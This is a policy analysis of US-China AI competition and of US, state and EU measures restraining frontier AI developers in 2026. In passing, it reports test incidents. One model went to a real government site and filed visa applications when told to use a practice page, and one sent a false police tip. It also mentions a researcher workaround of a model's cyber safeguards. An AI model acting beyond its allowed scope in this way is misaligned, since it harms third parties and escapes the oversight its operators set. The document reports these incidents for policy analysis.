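The emphasis of the warnings may matter more than whether people gave them. In the race models of Armstrong and of Fudenberg and Koh, a competitor speeds up when it badly wants to beat its rival and holds back when it expects a disaster to ruin it as well. An official who believes that superintelligence would win wars, but not that its owner might lose control of it, therefore has a strong reason to hurry. Yudkowsky and MIRI have tried to counter this by insisting that the winner would die along with everyone else, so there is nothing to race for. But safety researchers have little control over whether officials accept that argument or only the claim about power.

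## China's safety signals and the hope of mutual restraint

American officials who opposed limits on AI in 2025 often argued that China would keep developing AI without them. Some safety researchers hoped for mutual restraint, in which each government holds back its own developers because it expects the other to do the same. That would require fairly cautious leaders in Beijing and some way for Washington to know they were cautious.

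### Why two cautious governments might still race

Suppose the United States and China each choose between caution and racing, and both think AI is dangerous enough that joint caution is the best outcome. In each cell of this table, the first number is the outcome's value to the United States and the second is its value to China.

| | China is cautious | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US is cautious** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
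| **US races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the United States races while China is careful, the United States gains a lead but runs a higher risk of disaster, so it gets 3 instead of the 4 it would get if both were careful. If the United States is careful while China races, it falls behind and still faces the danger, so it gets 0. Game theorists call this an assurance problem because each side prefers joint caution but will not be cautious alone.

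The right choice for the United States depends on how likely it thinks Chinese caution is. At 80%, caution has an average payoff of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, and racing has one of 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.8. At 60%, caution averages 2.4 and racing 2.6. Racing becomes the better choice when the probability falls below two-thirds, so some loss of trust can start a race even if neither country's aims change.

Small doubts also add up. Washington might see a 20% chance that Chinese leaders want to win outright and will race whatever happens. It might also see a 20% chance that leaders who prefer joint caution will race anyway because they distrust Washington. Either doubt alone leaves an 80% chance of Chinese caution, which is enough, but the two together lower it to 64%, which is too low.

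Signals can restore trust only if a government that meant to race would be less likely to send them, so how hard a signal is to fake matters more than how sincere it sounds. If an observer thinks there is a 60% chance that a government is cautious, a speech that a racing government would give just as readily leaves that estimate at 60%. A step that a cautious government is three times as likely to take raises it to about 82%.

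Being able to spot cheating early helps too. If the United States could notice China's racing soon enough to recover some ground, being cautious alone would be worth 1 instead of 0, and the United States would need only 50% confidence that China would also be cautious. A large lead has a similar effect.

The table assumes that both governments take the danger seriously. A government that doesn't would value a lead above joint caution, and reassurance wouldn't make it hold back. China's signals therefore matter as evidence of whether its leaders believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and whether they would give anything up to prevent one.

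### China's signals of caution

Most of China's signals would cost a racing government very little.

| Signal | Cost of faking it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' statements | Very low | A speech limits no developer, though Chinese officials take cues from it |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan | Very low | It contains proposals without a clear way of carrying them out |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Low | It takes money and diplomacy, but also brings influence |
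| China AI Safety and Development Association | Low | It has no power over companies |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | Low to moderate | Its main readers are Chinese, so it would be a roundabout way to mislead foreigners |
| Company commitments | Low | Companies can break them without penalty |
| Holding back a finished model | Moderate | Rivals gain time and customers |
| Shanghai statement by scientists | Low for the government | It commits only the people who signed |

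Chinese leaders have fairly consistently voiced concern about AI safety in public. Concordia AI (2025), a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and follows Chinese policy, reported that one of the country's seven most senior officials warned at Davos in January 2025 about unrestrained AI competition. In Washington in September 2026, President Xi Jinping spoke of a responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Western safety researchers use similar language, but "human control" can also mean control by the Communist Party, which has its own reasons to dislike software it can't direct.

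In July 2025, three days after Trump's advisers published their Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* says the Global AI Governance Action Plan released there contained detailed safety proposals but left their implementation unclear. China also proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation but gave few details. The organisation existed by July 2026, and Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* reports that 29 countries signed up as founding members that month and that it aims to close the "intelligence gap" for developing countries. This aim is worthwhile and popular with governments that China wants as allies, but it is separate from restraining AI development.

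Leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) during the Paris summit as China's counterpart to the Western safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that it gave more standing to experts who seemed truly worried about catastrophic risks, and took a speech by Xi as a sign that they might be influencing the leadership. But in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, Geopolitechs expects the new cooperation organisation to replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance.

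The best evidence of what Chinese officials believe is probably the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, an influential standards committee that works with the country's internet regulator, published it in September 2024 and has updated it each September since. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) treat the second version as evidence of growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about losing control of AI. TC260 released the third version in September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, which also noted that month that the internet regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and to AI's use in biology.

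The framework guides companies but does not bind them, and other official work has moved more slowly. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* reported no urgency to pass a general AI law and found that China's first national AI security standards dealt with current harms instead of frontier risks. A major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of human-level AI but, according to *AI Safety in China #24*, ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon, a judgment many Western officials would have shared.

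Chinese companies have promised more on safety than they have done. Seventeen of them endorsed a set of safety commitments in the winter of 2024–25. They repeated the commitments in July 2025 with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but DeepSeek, which had alarmed Washington most, did not take part. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by autumn 2025. One exception to this weak record was the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, which worked with Concordia AI on a plan for reducing frontier risks and published its test results.

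Some Chinese companies later limited the release or use of their models. In September 2026 Concordia noted that Z.ai had released its model GLM-5.3 in stages, and in October that the makers of Kimi had curbed its use for cyberattacks. These are small steps, and a staged release can also be a way to sell access to a model before giving it away. But they are stronger signals than another joint pledge would be, because a company gives something up when it delays a finished model.

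In July 2025, Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Tsinghua University's Andrew Yao, signed a joint statement in Shanghai. They asked developers to show that their systems were safe before deploying them, and governments to agree on red lines that others could verify. Verification helps with an assurance problem, in which each side will hold back only if it trusts the other to do the same. Senior scientists at Chinese state institutions would probably not have signed if officials had objected, but it is much easier for officials to allow a statement than to act on it.

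### Signals of racing

China's 2017 national plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. In August 2025 the government launched AI Plus, an initiative to spread AI through the economy, which aims for more than 90% uptake of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2030. Participants in an unofficial US–China dialogue that autumn compared AI Plus with Trump's Action Plan and agreed that AI posed risks no single country could address alone, according to the consensus text published by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (NCUSCR, 2025).

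The AI Plus target measures how many people use AI, not how powerful the best model is, so a government could pursue it without trying to be first to superintelligence. The 2017 goal of "leading the world" fits a race better, although the phrase can mean several things.

China's open releases are harder to reconcile with caution. Chinese developers publish the weights of almost all their models, including strong ones. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) found that people around the world had adopted these models widely enough to affect AI safety and competition. Once the weights are public, neither the company nor the Chinese government can take them back, so a government that wanted to keep the option of restraint would be wary of letting companies publish the most capable ones. Xi reaffirmed the open-release policy in July 2026. In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*,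 a forum from Stanford's DigiChina, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China described speculation that companies would soon stop publishing models anyway, partly because training costs so much that they need the revenue.

But China gives its best models to its rivals and hesitates to buy foreign chips, which a country racing for a decisive lead would not do. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society wrote in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese officials had delayed purchases of Nvidia's H200, which Trump had allowed, because some of them feared dependence on American technology. Both policies look more like a long competition for markets and self-reliance than a race to superintelligence.

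The export controls that China proposed on 16 October 2026 reflect some caution and some rivalry. The commerce and science ministries want to add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, of agents that serve defence or vital infrastructure, and of some advanced AI chip designs. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that it would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of tools for finding software flaws.

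China's commerce ministry gave safety as a reason for considering export limits on some AI and other technologies. According to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026), the ministry wanted to prevent misuse, such as AI-written code that attacks infrastructure, and "the risk of losing control over technologies". In context, "losing control" means technology spreading beyond the state's control, not an AI escaping its operators.

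As a safety measure, the draft has large gaps. It exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers, and it does not cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a programming interface, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) noted. It also does not limit what Chinese companies may build or use at home. It would keep certain tools from foreigners, much as American controls do. Still, the ban on exporting malicious-code tools would cost some Chinese firms sales, and it would make sense as part of a joint effort to keep such tools from criminals. The ministries took comments until 15 November.

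### What the two governments have agreed

Official US-China talks on AI began under Biden, who agreed with Xi in San Francisco in November 2023 to start them. The first round took place in Geneva in May 2024. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes the meeting as a mismatch, in which the Americans sent technical experts, the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted towards politics and trade. Later that year, Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

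The United States and China had very little official contact on the subject in 2025. When Xi met Trump in South Korea that autumn, he said the two countries had good prospects for cooperation in AI. The American side did not acknowledge discussing it, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

The change came after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model had found previously unknown flaws in software. Lee wrote that Chinese officials first dismissed this as hype or an excuse to deny China access, then began to worry that American firms would have powerful hacking tools while Chinese telecoms and infrastructure stayed exposed. Trump visited Beijing in May, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) confirmed that he and Xi had agreed to hold talks on AI between their governments. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described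 the aim as keeping advanced models away from non-state groups.

On 20 September Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Later that week, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. Their statements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI". Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead in AI.

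Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be their first official work together on pre-release testing. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

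Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then, in the same interview, to "major" actions and operations, which would leave smaller ones to machines. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes Xi's call for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but doesn't mention a military agreement. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

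That same week the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### A neglected opening, or talk that binds nobody

One view is that Washington neglected a chance to cooperate with China on AI safety. Chinese institutions created CnAISDA, a counterpart to the Western safety institutes, in February 2025, just as Britain was renaming its own institute. Carnegie expected CnAISDA to have trouble engaging the United States, because the future of the American institute was uncertain and the administration preferred to talk about opportunity. Xi raised AI that autumn and got no public answer. At the Shenzhen meeting, he was still asking for coordination on safety while Trump rejected global regulation, according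 to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Paul Triolo, also of the Asia Society, argued that Mythos should lead to guardrails, crisis channels and cooperation on defence, not only to more export controls.

However, nothing agreed so far requires China or the United States to delay, change or stop a model. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. The unfulfilled Seoul promises are also a reason to doubt that Chinese companies would keep new ones.

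Both views are partly right. Washington ignored invitations to talk, and sixteen months passed between Trump's return to office and the agreement in Beijing. But there is no public record of China offering to limit its developers if the Americans limited theirs. When Washington agreed to talk in 2026, the result was a dialogue and an alert channel, which suggests that cooperation was possible but limited. The delay could still matter, because officials who had talked through 2025 might by now have known each other well enough to use the channel.

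People who favour the talks also disagree about what to ask for. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants agreements that would put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. Triolo wants the two governments to define red lines for cyber operations, biosecurity and model theft. Mark MacCarthy, who welcomed the Paris summit's retreat from talk of extinction, and Carl Schonander think both proposals ask too much too soon. They want technical experts to meet regularly and share methods for testing models and reducing risks, without bargaining. They call this "parallel" action, a word they borrow from Matt Sheehan of Carnegie, because each side does what it thinks wise without requiring a concession in return.

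Parallel action works well when caution benefits each country regardless of what the other does. Neither country gains from letting software launch its nuclear missiles, or from a model that helps terrorists make a pathogen, so neither needs assurance that the other will be cautious too. But a country that slows frontier development alone may fall behind. If the talks keep to what MacCarthy and Schonander propose, they will leave out the kind of restraint that safety researchers most wanted from the two governments.

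Export controls further complicate the hope of mutual restraint. McGuire supports tightening them to keep the American lead as large as possible, and says this need not prevent cooperation on safety. A larger lead would make it safer for the United States to be cautious first. But it could also convince Chinese leaders that Washington means to win, which would make them less likely to hold back in return.

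Modest talks could still build some of the trust that a stronger agreement would need. The incident channel is the most interesting part. A government that was cheating would not report itself, but one that admitted its own model had escaped a test would be giving its main rival an embarrassing secret, which a government that only wanted to look cautious would be unlikely to do.

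## What counts as government restraint

In 2026 American officials tested new models before release, warned companies not to hide accidents, and kept Anthropic's most capable public model off the market for 18 days. Few people had expected this a year earlier. It might look like a recovery to someone who had given up on governments in 2025, but Congress had still not passed a law on frontier models, and companies voluntarily did most of what officials asked. Whether this was the restraint researchers had hoped for depends on how restraint is defined.

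### Four questions to ask of a measure

Four questions help to decide whether a measure counts as state restraint, meaning that it makes a developer act differently for the sake of safety:

1. Does it bind? A developer that ignores it should risk a fine, a lawsuit or a shutdown, and not merely bad publicity.
2. Does it reach the leading developers? A rule that holds back one company hands the lead to its rivals, and a rule that misses the most capable models does little about catastrophe.
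3. Does it act before harm? Nobody can put a catastrophe right afterwards, so officials have to act on signs of danger.
4. Is its purpose safety? That means preventing serious harm from a model, whether the cause is a criminal user, a careless developer or the model itself.

Airliner certification meets all four criteria. The November 2026 votes against data centres do not meet the last one, because few of the voters were thinking about dangerous models.

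The purpose of a measure matters, even though a dangerous model is just as unavailable if officials block it for a bad reason. Officials drop a measure once they have what they wanted from it, and if they wanted something other than safety, the danger may still be there. Their speeches are a poorer guide to their purpose than what the company would have to do to make them relent. If it would have to make the model safer, the purpose is probably safety.

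The four questions classify measures by kind, not strength. A law could satisfy all four and require only a one-page form, so it also matters what developers did differently because of the law.

### Order 14409 and the signing that Trump called off

Trump's main AI order of 2026 grew out of alarm about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos. Soon after Anthropic announced the model in April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting to warn Wall Street's chief executives. Officials drafted an order under which companies would voluntarily share such models with the government, and several companies planned to send executives to the signing on 21 May.

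Trump cancelled the event. He told reporters that America was leading China and everybody else, and that he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead" (O'Brien, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, 2026). He signed a version on 2 June without a ceremony. An earlier draft had asked companies for 90 days of access to a new model, and the signed order asks for at most 30 (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026). This is a very clear example of competitiveness framing, because the measure was mild and the companies were ready to applaud it, but the president still delayed it in case it reduced the country's lead.

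The text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of it concerns the defence of government computers. In section 3, Trump told officials to create a classified test of how good a model is at hacking, and gave the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) the job of deciding which models are good enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to do three things:

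- ask the government whether a model they are building is covered;
- give officials access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as banks and power companies;
- help officials choose those partners.

The section ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

Biden's repealed order was stronger in that it required companies to report to the government. It also covered biological weapons and models that evade human control, while Trump's test covers only hacking. That test would miss a model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. But Trump's officials can examine the model itself, whereas Biden's received companies' reports of their own tests. Trump's officials also identify dangerous models by what they can do, which is more accurate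 than judging them by the computing power used to train them.

The Congressional Research Service said the scheme could leave gaps if big developers declined to take part, officials defined covered models too narrowly, or 30 days proved too short to find the risks. The leading companies did agree to the detailed framework at a White House meeting on 4 August. Outsiders can't easily judge the other two concerns, because the threshold for covered models is classified, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported, and the administration has kept the framework private.

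According to leaked details in Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, the framework appears to cover only closed models, not those whose weights anyone can download. It would therefore miss the Chinese models that worry Washington most and American models with public weights. One reported provision, stricter than expected, would require a company to limit its own employees' access to a model during the review. Developers often use a new model internally for months before they release it, and most proposals for regulation have overlooked this, so the provision could matter a good deal if officials apply it.

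Critics on opposite sides of the regulation debate objected. Americans for Responsible Innovation said a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only the companies can read it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and said it was more arbitrary than anything Biden had done. The administration's conduct in June supports that description, though the order itself doesn't.

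### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted organisations that defend software. That Friday afternoon, the government ordered Anthropic under export control law to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody.

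Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards that made it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other models on the market could find them too. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its own small, cheap Haiku 4.5, and all of them could write the attack code. But in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's response to the problem. Officials may also have feared that a group linked to China would use the gap to access Mythos, but that rests on anonymous sources.

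The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, also got Anthropic to promise that it would look for security problems and repair them, tell officials when it found people misusing its models, and contribute to standards for later ones, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

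This was the most forceful restraint on a frontier developer in 2025 or 2026. Officials immediately stopped a model that was already on sale, at a real cost to the company, before anyone had shown that the model had caused harm. It is the clearest exception to the competitiveness framing.

The directive's purpose is harder to determine. Its text restricted access by nationality, so an American who wanted to misuse Fable 5 could have kept access while Anthropic's own foreign engineers lost theirs. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it an escalation in the use of export controls, which exist to keep technology from foreigners. But getting the directive lifted mostly meant making the model harder to misuse, which suggests safety was a large part of the aim.

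The government may have shut down Anthropic's models out of spite over the company's quarrel with the Pentagon. On the day Trump signed the June order, Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute warned that giving one official so much discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic. The shutdown came ten days later, though the government used a different power. There is no proof of spite, and officials soon asked Anthropic's main rival to hold back as well. Still, outsiders cannot tell whether spite played a part, which is a weakness of the method.

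It also worked on thin evidence, if Anthropic's account is right. The company says government testers examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic complied but argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt new releases across the industry. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a process set by law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

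### A request to OpenAI

On 25 June, while Fable 5 was still switched off, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to limit a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, and customers needed government clearance to use the model, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). The company said it would have preferred to release the model differently.

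Government testers then examined GPT-5.6 further, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer their questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after announcing the limits. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a green light, a White House official objected that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decided when to release models.

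That was legally correct. But OpenAI had just seen the government switch off its closest competitor's best model, which gave the request more weight. The official also said that Trump's June order bars compulsory licensing, but the order states only that section 3 doesn't authorise a licence. The government can still use other laws, as it did on 12 June.

For five days at the end of June, officials kept the newest models of both Anthropic and OpenAI from the general public. Under the race models, this is the right kind of restraint, because neither company lost ground to the other by waiting. But the overlap was accidental, rested on two different legal bases, and was over by July.

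### The Accord and the task force

During the summer several companies disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during tests. Trump responded on 29 September with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he signed with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Amazon and Microsoft are not among the six companies that Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists. The companies agreed to have four layers of checks:

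- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, covering hacking, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor who does the same;
- a committee of independent board members who receive all the reports and make sure that somebody fixes the problems.

This is a sensible design that closely resembles how large listed companies check their accounts. But financial auditors work to detailed legal standards and can lose their licence or be sued, while standards for AI audits hardly exist yet. The companies promised to meet regularly to write them. None of the four layers commits a company to hold a model back, which the Seoul commitments of 2024 did on paper.

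Trump compared the Accord to a constitution and called it "morally binding". It creates no legal duties, though according to its text, laws or regulations might follow. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's adviser, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

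Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by four officials and chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its first case involved a model that Anthropic had asked, during a test, to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real State Department site and filed the form there. It submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. In another test, in July, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and Anthropic didn't notice until late September. The task force told companies to disclose such incidents immediately and warned that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated.

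The group adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the members commissioned a report from Trump's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological risks, and "model control and accountability". Emil Michael, a defence under secretary, is to build a system for companies to report hacks and other failures. The members didn't discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

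The next day NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency published advice on preparing for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. It includes an official definition of a model escaping control, which American policy had lacked since the repeal of Biden's order. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a "control incident" happens when an agent, without instruction, does something significant that defeats the limits or oversight its operator put in place. This includes incidents that affect nobody outside the company, but not those caused mainly by a hacker's instructions. The agencies also ask about near-misses, and they want companies to keep tamper-proof logs and strengthen their controls before restarting a system.

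All of this advice is voluntary, but it would be a large improvement if companies followed it. Regular reports would show which safeguards fail repeatedly and give officials evidence from real events. But the reports would come after something had gone wrong, so they could prevent harm only when learning from a small failure helped avoid a larger one.

On 3 December the heads of the task force and the company leaders set deadlines for four of the Accord's main goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Companies are to hire their outside auditors by the end of the month. Deadlines make broken promises easy to see, though they don't make promises enforceable. The Seoul commitments also had a deadline, which several companies missed.

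### Subpoenas, and promises that may acquire legal force

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the only federal body that has begun to use compulsory powers on several developers. CBS News reported in mid-October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic acknowledged that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

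The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It can't decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and it usually acts after customers have a complaint. But a company deceives the public if it advertises a safeguard it doesn't have, and the same reasoning might apply to a company that signs the Accord and never hires an auditor. The FTC would have to show that customers relied on the promise, which could be difficult. If it succeeded, it could enforce some commitments that companies had considered voluntary.

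WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these agree with what they tell Congress and regulators. This is good legal advice but somewhat bad for safety, because cautious companies may promise less. Hoefer sees a similar problem with incident reports, since an honest account of what failed, and when the engineers knew, is what a prosecutor or plaintiff would want. In October 2026, one part of the government was asking Anthropic to be candid while another was serving it with subpoenas.

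### The Pentagon against Anthropic

The US government used some of its strongest powers against an AI company for a reason unrelated to making AI safer. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused to accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from its contracts.

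The courts split over the designations. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1, and the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, described the ruling as still standing in mid-November.

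The designation is binding and it hurt Anthropic, but it works against restraint, because Anthropic could have ended the dispute by giving up limits it had set out of caution. Other developers may have learned that refusing the government a dangerous use of their models can hurt their business. The Pentagon does have a respectable argument. A military can't depend on a tool that its maker might alter or withdraw in the middle of a war, and many people would rather have an elected government than a company decide how soldiers use it.

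### California, New York and the European Union

The measures that best fit the idea of government restraint come from outside Washington. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish a risk report before releasing a new model, and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

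SB 53 turns a frontier safety policy from a promise into a legal duty, roughly as METR hoped in 2023. But the company still writes the plan, decides how strict it is, and can change it if it publishes the change and the reasons. A million-dollar penalty is also small for a company that spends billions on computing power. The visa applications and the false police tip would probably not have counted as serious incidents, because the law's definitions mostly require injury, or deception that points to a much greater risk of catastrophe.

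New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have forbidden companies to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the clearest legal restraint on AI that any American legislature has approved. Before signing, the governor got legislators to drop that ban so the act would match California's law. The final act requires developers to publish and follow safety plans and to report incidents within 72 hours. It also creates a state office to oversee developers and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeat offenders. The Trump administration's campaign to override state laws threatens both New York's act and California's law.

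The EU's AI Act goes further. Makers of general-purpose models have had duties under it since August 2025, and the strictest apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the EU presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, as the training company Enterprise DNA noted. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

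On paper this passes all four parts of the test, but the Commission has had its powers for only four months, and using them against an American company would provoke an administration that has already told Europe not to tighten its rules. A developer might also release a model everywhere except Europe. That would protect Europeans from some kinds of misuse but not from a model that escapes control in California.

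### The results

| Measure | Binds? | Reaches leading developers? | Acts before harm? | For safety? | What developers did differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14409 | No | Yes, if their models are closed | Yes | Yes, for hacking only | Agreed to offer models for review |
| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes | One company | Yes | Partly | Withdrew both models for 18 days and added a classifier |
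| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | Not in law | One company | Yes | Mostly | Delayed general release by 13 days |
| White House Accord | No | Most of them | Yes | Yes | Promised outside auditors by the end of December |
| Task force | Not yet | Yes | Partly | Yes | Faced pressure to report incidents quickly |
| FTC inquiry | Yes, to answer questions | Several | Mostly after | Consumer protection | Had to produce documents and testimony |
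| Pentagon designation | Yes | One company | No | No | Nothing that improved safety |
| SB 53 | Yes, with small fines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Published plans they must follow |
| RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing required yet |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Yes | Those that sell in Europe | Yes | Yes | Must assess and reduce risks |

Officials in Washington either placed requirements on one company at a time or asked the whole industry to act voluntarily. They never imposed a safety rule on all the leading developers, which only a government can do. California and the EU have imposed such rules, but California's requires little, and it is not yet clear how firmly the European Commission will enforce the EU's.

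### Whether 2026 reversed the turn of 2025

Some people saw a reversal. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described a White House that had set out to free AI from government but, 15 months later, was preparing to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful models. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, welcomed the June order but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

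The administration denied that it had changed course. The White House's fact sheet for the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), says that Trump eliminated Biden's AI policies and lists the Action Plan and the order against state laws as part of the same policy. The Congressional Research Service also thought that the June order continued an existing shift from safety, such as making models follow human values, to security against attackers.

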